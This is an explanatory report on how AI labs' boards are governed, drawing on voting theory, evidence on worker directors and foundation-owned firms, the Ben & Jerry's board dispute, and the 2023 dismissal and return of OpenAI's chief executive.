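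Starting the project also takes three votes, and director 1 has the least reason to support it, so director 2's vote is needed. She thinks the project would be worth $110 million if she could cancel it at any time, but only $95 million if it continues until director 3 gives up. She votes no, so the project doesn't start. Each of the four directors would have started it if they alone could decide when to stop.

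A fifth director would solve this problem. If the five differ only in how optimistic they are, the middle one has the deciding vote on both starting and stopping a project, and she will not start one that she expects to manage badly. Garlappi and colleagues connect this to the common advice that boards should have an odd number of seats. The problem can return if some directors have vetoes or if they disagree about more than one thing. A lab's directors might disagree about both a model's likely revenue and its danger, so an odd number of seats protects them less.

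*Ambiguity and the Corporation* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2017) found the same kind of failure in a group that acts on a weighted average of its members' beliefs. New information can give some members more influence over a later decision, and those who expect to be overruled then oppose the investment from the start. Trading can help because the member who values the project most can buy out the others. But Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake to sell, so they cannot settle a disagreement with the founders this way.

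In *Shareholder-manager disagreement and corporate investment*, Thakor and Whited found that real companies invest less when a proxy for disagreement between stockholders and managers is higher. This supports a general link between disagreement and lower investment, but it does not test what happens inside a boardroom. Lower investment is also not always a loss to society, because the directors in these models judge a project by what it is worth to them, and a project they all like could still harm people outside the company.

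### What directors know

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they supervise, so they may not fully understand what they are voting on.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best for the company. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors more, he gets better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely. He may tell an independent board less because it is a tougher monitor.

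Suppose a lab's safety test gives an ambiguous result a week before a launch. If the chief executive expects some directors to demand a delay, he has a reason to describe the result briefly and in general terms. A friendlier board might get a full account but be less willing to act on it. Letting safety staff report test results directly to the board would weaken this trade-off, although they would still depend on the chief executive for their budgets and careers.

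In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over what is decided. A board can reverse an executive's proposal, but if it knows much less than the executive, it will usually approve the proposal because its own choice might be worse.

In their model, the board learns enough to choose its favorite project with probability E, and the executive does so with probability e. The executive's proposal goes through when he is informed and the board is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 20% and e is 90%, the board makes its own choice 20% of the time and approves the executive's proposal 72% of the time. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither knows enough to act. The executive therefore has real authority over most decisions, even though the board has formal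 authority over all of them. This matters most when their aims differ, because otherwise the board might have chosen the same project itself.

If the board informed itself half the time, the executive's share would fall to 45%, assuming he worked as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole expect him to work less hard, since he has less reason to look for good projects if the board is likely to overrule him. Closer supervision therefore gives the board more control but reduces the executive's initiative.

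They also found that a board with less time is more likely to approve a proposal without much investigation. Directors may have only a few days to review a model if a competitor is about to release a similar one. Too many responsibilities have the same effect, because directors cannot study everything.

Having several constituencies on the board can either strengthen or weaken its oversight. Directors who distrust each other may each study a proposal instead of relying on a colleague, and one of them may veto it. But when several people benefit from supervision, each may leave the work to the others. An executive may also be able to exploit these divisions by promising investors an early launch and trustees a larger safety team in return for their votes. If the board can intervene only by unanimous agreement, the executive needs the support of just one director to prevent it.

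Executives may draw real authority from the loyalty of employees or investors whom the company needs, as well as from information. OpenAI's directors discovered this in 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and he returned within days.

### When more directors decide better

A single decision-maker would have none of these problems but would make mistakes that a group might avoid. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a group's majority is more likely to be right than any one member.

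Suppose seven directors must judge whether a model's safeguards work, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 87% of the time, so the board will make less than half as many mistakes as a single director would.

If four of the seven directors always vote together, they decide every question, and the board's chance of being right falls back to 70%. If only three vote together and the other four vote independently, the board is right about 77% of the time. Giving constituencies their own seats makes voting in groups more likely, because directors who owe their seats to the same people tend to share advisers and loyalties.

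The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence can lead people to make the same mistake even if they vote in secret and never talk to each other. Suppose a board's briefing is sound 80% of the time, and each director is right 80% of the time when it is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each director is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of seven would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent, but because they share a briefing, it is right only about 80% of the time. Adding directors would hardly help, since a larger board would be almost certain to go wrong whenever the briefing was misleading. A second, independent source of information would help more than several new directors who read the same briefing.

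Condorcet's result also requires directors to be right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of seven directors would be right about 29% of the time.

A board of constituencies fits least well with the assumption that each question has a correct answer that every director is trying to find. The question of whether a safeguard will stop most attempts to misuse a model has a correct answer, but the question of whether to release the model may not if one director is asking whether it will make money and another whether it will put strangers at risk. Their votes then reflect how many seats each interest has, so a larger majority is no evidence of a better decision. A board could make better use of its directors' combined judgment by voting first on the facts, such as how likely a model is to cause a certain harm, and then on how much risk to accept. But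 directors who know how the second vote will go could still skew their answers in the first.

### Voting rules and what they cost

A casting vote is an extra vote that the chair may use to break a tie. It is quick and needs no outsider, but on a board split evenly between two groups, it gives control to the chair's group. Many chairs also influence which proposals the board considers. Even Anthropic's board of seven needs a way to deal with ties, since a vacancy or a conflict of interest could leave six directors voting.

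An independent director who votes only to break ties avoids giving one group a standing advantage. But the groups must first agree on that person, which can cause a dispute, and whoever gets the role becomes the obvious person to lobby. A tie-breaker who attends few meetings will know less than the executives and may approve whatever they recommend.

Neither device solves the kind of deadlock Donaldson and colleagues describe. In their model, directors vote down an improvement by a clear majority, so there is no tie to break. Ties do matter in the four-director example from Garlappi and colleagues, where a casting vote has the same effect as a fifth director because one person's judgment then decides both when to start and when to stop.

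A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as five votes out of seven. It prevents some mistakes and causes others. The table gives the results for seven independent directors who each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Votes needed to release | Chance of approving a safe model | Chance of approving an unsafe model |
| --- | --- | --- |
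| 4 of 7 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 of 7 | 65% | 3% |
| 6 of 7 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 8% | 0.02% |

A board that requires five votes instead of four blocks about three quarters of the unsafe releases that would otherwise get through, but also about a quarter of the safe ones. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, the stricter rule is better when the harm from releasing an unsafe model is more than about 2.3 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks would put that ratio far higher.

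The benefit depends on which decision needs the extra votes. A five-vote requirement favors caution when it applies to releasing a model, but it protects the product when it applies to withdrawing a model already on sale. Supermajorities can also stop a cycle. In the earlier example, each winning option had the support of two of the three equal groups, so under a rule requiring more than two thirds, no option could beat another and the board would keep its existing default.

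A veto lets one person or group block a decision alone. A general veto lets its holder hold up unrelated business until the others make concessions, and it can bring back the underinvestment that an odd number of seats prevents. But vetoes also have advantages. Ali and colleagues found that an agenda setter who can add side payments to her proposals can get her way under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. Without a veto, then, a chief executive who could offer each group something it wanted might assemble a majority for almost anything. Donaldson and colleagues add that slowing change can stop directors from replacing a good policy with a worse one for tactical reasons.

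A veto limited to named matters, such as the OpenAI charity's power to halt a model's release, keeps much of the protection of a broader veto and gives its holder fewer chances to block decisions to win concessions. The parties must then agree on what the veto covers, such as whether an upgrade to an existing model counts as a release. The holder also needs enough information to know when to use it. A veto over releases does not let its holder order more testing or a larger safety budget.

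## How have firms with mixed boards and owners performed outside AI?

Companies in other industries have tried most of the governance arrangements that the AI labs use. Employees have sat on company boards in Germany and the Nordic countries for decades, start-up investors routinely share boards with founders, and foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the closest precedent for the labs.

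### Worker directors in Germany

German stock corporations have two boards. An executive board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives and often approves large investments. In most companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents stockholders, can break ties. Stockholder directors can therefore win any vote under either rule if they vote together.

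Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, compared large listed companies where workers held half of the board seats with others where they held a third. The companies with half traded at a discount of about 31% to the others. That would be a large effect for seats that cannot outvote the stockholders, but a company's size determines which rule applies, so the discount may reflect other differences between larger and smaller companies. Companies can also cross the threshold as their workforces grow and shrink, or choose to stay below it.

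*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares German firms founded before and after a cutoff date, rather than firms above and below a size threshold. Until 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of board seats. A reform then kept the rule permanently for existing corporations but abolished it for those founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they have more than 500 employees. The cutoff came from a last-minute political compromise, which left founders little time to plan around it, and the number of new companies did not jump after the date.

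The researchers compared companies founded within two years of the cutoff, using social security records and company accounts. They estimated that worker directors raised pay by 0.4% to 2.3%, and in their simplest comparisons they could rule out an effect above 4%. Output per worker, measured as value added, was 2% to 8% higher. Companies with worker directors also had more capital, although an influential theory predicted that investors would invest less if workers could use their board seats to claim the returns. The size of the increase in capital is uncertain. A summary of the 2019 version by Jäger and colleagues reported an increase of 40% to 50%, but that version used a different sample.

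These results do not refute Gorton and Schmid, because the two studies measure different changes in worker representation. Gorton and Schmid studied the effect of giving workers half the board seats rather than a third, in large listed companies. Jäger and colleagues studied the effect of giving them a third rather than none, mostly in small companies that have no stock price. A few worker directors might improve the flow of information, while a block that needs only one defector from the other side to win a vote might worry stockholders.

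Even the effect of giving workers half the board seats is in doubt. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that skilled workers in companies with such boards were better protected from layoffs when their industry slumped, and accepted 3.3% lower wages in exchange. Stockholders were neither better nor worse off, which is hard to reconcile with a 31% discount.

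### The Nordic studies

In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) compared how covered and uncovered companies changed afterward. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved slightly at most. Company survival, productivity and capital per worker rose a little. In interviews and surveys, people described the seats more as a way to share information than as a source of power.

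In Norway, people who work for companies with worker directors earn more and have steadier incomes. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, found that the directors themselves had little or no effect after accounting for company size and union membership. Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and more unionized, and such companies pay better anyway. Bøhren and Strøm (2010), in *Governance and Politics*, found that listed Norwegian companies created more value for their owners when no employees sat on the board. That is a correlation, and the same kinds of differences between companies could explain it.

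### What a minority of seats can show

None of these studies covered a company in which workers could outvote the stockholders. The nearest case is German coal and steel, where a 1951 law gave workers half the board seats in larger companies. According to Jäger and colleagues, a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar found that wages there rose 6% relative to other industries, but it relied on industry-wide wage tables, so anything else that happened to coal and steel in those years could have affected the result.

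Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation each choose a majority of the directors, so evidence about directors who can always be outvoted is of little use for predicting what these directors would do with their majority. It is more useful for judging proposals to give a lab's employees or a public body one or two seats. Directors in those seats would probably learn a lot and cost the company little, but they might change few decisions.

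Worker representatives could still have more influence than their share of votes suggests. German supervisory boards reportedly make most decisions unanimously, and Jäger and colleagues note that this leaves room for worker representatives to have real authority without a majority. Boards might also vote unanimously because they settle disputes before the meeting or leave the hardest questions off the agenda.

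Worker directors also have different motives from mission directors. They usually work for the company and lose their income if it fails, so they have more reason to compromise than a trustee with no financial stake or a person who thinks the company's product could kill people.

### How control moves in start-ups

Start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them negotiate how to divide board seats. Ewens and Malenko (2020) found in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* that founders typically control the board at first. After the second round of financing, founders and investors usually share control, and an independent director holds the deciding vote. Investors tend to gain control in later rounds.

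A company might start with two founders and one investor on its board. A second fund then takes a seat and the two sides agree on an independent director, so neither side can win a vote without persuading that director. After two more funding rounds, investors might hold three of the five seats. Ewens and Malenko think independent directors mainly mediate while founders and investors share control, and mainly advise once investors have control.

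This description of what companies do suggests that shared control is often a stage that lasts until a company needs more money than its founders can raise on their own terms, but it cannot show that another path would have worked worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more than ordinary start-ups without giving investors a majority of the board. Investors accepted this because they badly wanted the shares, and they might not in a worse market.

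A start-up's independent director needs the approval of both founders and investors to get the job. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company, so a trustee's views can be much further from what investors would accept.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Danish industrial foundations are nonprofits that control ordinary businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. No one owns the foundations. Hansmann's theory suggests that these businesses would perform poorly, because the people who control them cannot keep the profits.

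*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations did no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

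Selection makes these findings hard to interpret. A founder can endow a foundation only with a company that is worth something, and is more likely to do so if the company is stable and profitable enough not to need new investors. Such a company would probably have lasted longer under any owner. Nobody has assigned foundation ownership at random, and there is no natural experiment comparable to the German cutoff date.

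*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more distance between the people running the foundation and those running the company, for instance because different people sat on the two boards. The foundation then judges the company somewhat as an outside owner would. At OpenAI, by contrast, nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

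Danish foundations can act forcefully. In October 2025, after a steep fall in Novo Nordisk's share price, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave because they disagreed with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. But the foundation was trying to fix a business problem that other stockholders also wanted fixed. Its goals under its charter are to provide a stable basis for the company and to support science and humanitarian work, and both are easier when the company does well. If a foundation might have to stop its company from selling its best product, its goals could conflict with the company's success.

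### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and gave it a reputation for supporting left-wing causes. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to keep a board that would protect its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the fullest account of the deal. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to a related dispute.

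The Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors and could be dismissed only if a majority of them requested it. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand, including the power to block uses of the trademark. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported. The independent directors could therefore object to decisions but had no staff to carry out their own.

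This arrangement worked tolerably for two decades. The directors supported causes through ice cream flavors and public statements, and they say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. They also considered suing Unilever more than once.

The dispute became public in July 2021, when the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The independent directors had not agreed to that statement and told NBC so. Israeli law forbids a company that sells in some places under Israel's control from refusing to sell in others, so Fried and Reiter think that leaving the West Bank would in practice have meant leaving Israel.

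At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Ben & Jerry's licensee in Israel sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's directors then sued Unilever and won a settlement that included two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups and, after an amendment, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. They sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had withheld money and censored their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the censorship.

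Unilever moved its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight serving directors had left by January, and that the two who stayed had links to Magnum and Unilever.

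In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They can still sue on their own behalf to challenge the new eligibility rules and seek the missed payments. The judge called the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

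Days later the company named three new independent directors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the brand until the parent company cut off the money in 2025. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that a company-backed audit found weak financial controls at the charity, which disputes the findings.

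Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reported on 1 December that the charity still expected to close by the end of the year. Ben & Jerry's has done better commercially than in its governance. Magnum reports that the brand's sales grew more than 9% in the third quarter, and its annual revenue exceeds $1 billion.

### Guardians who do too much

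Fried and Reiter use this history to criticize the AI labs. They call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests clash sharply with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling charities have much the same interests as investors.

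| Company | What the guardians control | Can investors remove them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | Social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving | Not by vote; the parent company forced them out with rules that are still in dispute |
| OpenAI, from 2019 | The whole business | No |
| Anthropic | The election of a majority of directors | Yes, if a large enough majority of stockholders agrees |

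The usual worry is that guardians will be too weak, because the company depends on investors for money and on employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Nobody can dismiss them or tie their pay to how well they serve humanity, so they may both hurt investors and set back their own mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales, and the licensee gained permanent rights. At OpenAI, the board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, partly over safety, but he returned and most of the directors left.

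Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic's arrangement as safer for investors because a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust, a power they call a kill switch. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to give way when investors strongly oppose their plans. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

The evidence for harm to Unilever's investors is weaker than Fried and Reiter suggest. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but also that it had just published disappointing results. The headline of the Business Insider article they cite gives rising commodity prices as the reason. They also count the departure of Unilever's chief executive among the events of the dispute, although the Reuters headline in their footnote mentions a failed deal with the drug company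 GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion.

It is also debatable whether the directors who acted as Ben & Jerry's guardians had too much power. One could as easily conclude that they had enough to start disputes with Unilever but too little to win them. Unilever rewrote their announcement, gave away the rights they were trying to withhold, and cut off their charity, and its successor then changed the rules on who could serve. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of those rule changes is in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone acted as if the directors could not be removed. That is fair, but the directors lost nearly every dispute in which Unilever was willing to use its control of money and staff.

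Three companies are also a small sample, and Fried and Reiter chose the definition that selected them. The most useful part of their argument, which does not depend on the number of companies, is that guardians need to work out how the owner, employees and customers will respond before they act. The Ben & Jerry's directors seem not to have done so.

### Larger sums and harm to strangers

Ben & Jerry's never had to raise money while its directors fought with Unilever. A frontier lab may need tens of billions of dollars within a year, and an investor who dislikes the guardians of its mission can decline to provide it. Foundation-owned companies usually avoid this pressure by borrowing little and growing slowly. When Carlsberg wanted to make a very large acquisition, the Carlsberg Foundation first changed its charter, in 2007, so that it could own a smaller share of the company's capital while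 keeping a majority of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same trade on a much larger scale. It preserves formal control, but the Danish evidence comes from foundation-owned companies that rarely needed so much money from investors.

These studies, like Hansmann's evidence from surviving firms, leave out harm to outsiders, which the labs' special boards exist to prevent. A delay that cost an AI lab's investors $10 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point, but it would appear as a loss in every dataset described here.

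Fried and Reiter object that a few cautious companies protect the public very little, since competitors will take whatever business they turn down. This objection is strong when several labs are about to release similar models, but weaker when one lab is well ahead, because its delay might give governments and security teams some months to prepare.

Timing may be the largest difference between the Ben & Jerry's dispute and a similar one at an AI lab. Ben & Jerry's gave its licensee more than seventeen months' notice, and Unilever used that time to reverse the decision before it took effect. A board that wants to stop a model has to act before the release, because nobody can recall the model's weights once people outside the lab have downloaded them.

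## Why was the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 reversed?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were giving up their seats, although they still had the legal power to keep him out. Much of the evidence about why they reversed the decision comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company. A jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it ruled on Musk's claims about the charity's mission, not on whether the board had been right about Altman.

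### The 2023 board and the company below it

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the whole organization. Since 2019 it had raised money through a capped-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft's limit was 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, or $100 billion. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that a cap larger than 90% of public companies would constrain anyone much.

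The directors had no duty to earn these returns. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, explains that OpenAI's charter directed them to represent the interests of "humanity", that a majority of them could add or remove directors, and that the board answered only to itself. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees knew this because OpenAI printed such rules in large purple boxes at the start of their paperwork.

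Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then but had no seat on the board and no vote for directors. It could veto some major decisions, including mergers and changes to the company's structure, because it had supplied 85% of the money from investors in 2019. GeekWire's list of these decisions does not include the choice of a chief executive.

The board had six members, three of whom also worked for the company.

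| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | After the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Dismissed | Chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his board seat | Returned to the company but not the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
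| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for it | Left the board |

Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier that year, reducing the board from nine members to six. The four directors who dismissed Altman were just enough for a majority of six, but would have needed a fifth vote on the larger board. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with him (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

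### How the directors built their case

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever told her about serious concerns. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor and said no single act led to the decision, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She and McCauley already had their own complaints, including that they had learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to GeekWire, Altman responded that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release.

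The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them.

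The memo named people whom the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not speak to several of them, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. One section concerned what Altman had said about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

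Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he criticized the board's process without withdrawing his view of Altman, so his testimony did not simply favor one side.

### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Murati that night.

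Murati called Microsoft on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. In the public announcement, the board wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI (2023)). They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep working for the company under Murati. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

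Microsoft spent Saturday preparing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. By that evening its lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, which they could file on Monday morning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed an estimate that taking on OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested stock would cost about $25 billion.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He didn't know which side had approached the other first.

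The board said on Sunday that it stood by its decision. But Murati was working to bring Altman back, and that night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors and all the current directors resigned (*OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*). The Associated Press obtained a copy with enough signatures for a majority of the 770 staff, but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023)). By the end of the day the letter had 747 signatures, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI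 board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

The two sides settled on Tuesday. During the negotiations, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon (GeekWire). Altman eventually proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky, but Summers joined the board. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an outside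 review of what had happened. OpenAI announced later that month that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

### The outside review and the conflicting accounts

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. When the board announced his departure, it had said the decision followed a "deliberative review process".

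WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive for much less serious conduct than would require dismissal, so the finding does not mean that the directors were wrong. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

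OpenAI never published a full report of the review, and both directors who supervised it had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

The accounts differ most over safety. WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, while Fried and Reiter describe it as partly about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley later testified that they doubted whether they could trust what he told them, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. These accounts are compatible if the directors thought no particular model was too dangerous but no longer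 expected to be told if one was.

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Microsoft's executives suspected a more personal dispute. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Sutskever's long wait for a friendlier board gives this some support, but a personal dispute would not explain why three outside directors agreed with him.

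### Staff and investors could leave

One explanation is that the board had formal authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI's staff and investors had real authority because the company could not run without them. If so, the directors would be expected to give way once enough employees could credibly threaten to leave. The order of events fits this explanation. Microsoft offered jobs on Sunday night, nearly all employees had signed a letter threatening to leave by the end of Monday, and the board settled on Tuesday.

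After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman, and they could legally have refused to reinstate him indefinitely. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to do its work, and Altman would have been building AI where they had no authority.

Investors and employees had agreed to a structure in which they could not choose the board, but employees could still leave. Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat to leave much stronger, because 770 people no longer had to find new jobs separately. Microsoft had a great deal of influence over whether Altman returned, but less over who would supervise him. Nadella testified that he had no formal power over the choice of directors, and The American Bazaar reports that none of the 13 or 14 candidates Microsoft suggested joined the board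 at first.

Some evidence fits less well with the view that the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft changed the board's mind. Altman texted Murati that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back, which suggests they were wavering before Microsoft announced its offer. Early on Monday, Murati told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit. During the crisis, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A director who believed that would care less about a threat to leave. She and her colleagues still settled, perhaps because most of what worried them would have continued at Microsoft.

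It is also uncertain how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, and refusing to sign becomes awkward once most colleagues have signed. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

### The board gave few reasons

The staff's power to leave explains how they could win, but not why they wanted Altman back so strongly. Perhaps they would have reacted differently if they had known the board's reasons. This would predict that people who asked for reasons and did not get them would turn against the board, and that people who knew the evidence would support it.

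The evidence fits the first prediction well. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI declined to answer journalists' questions about Altman's alleged lack of candor. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

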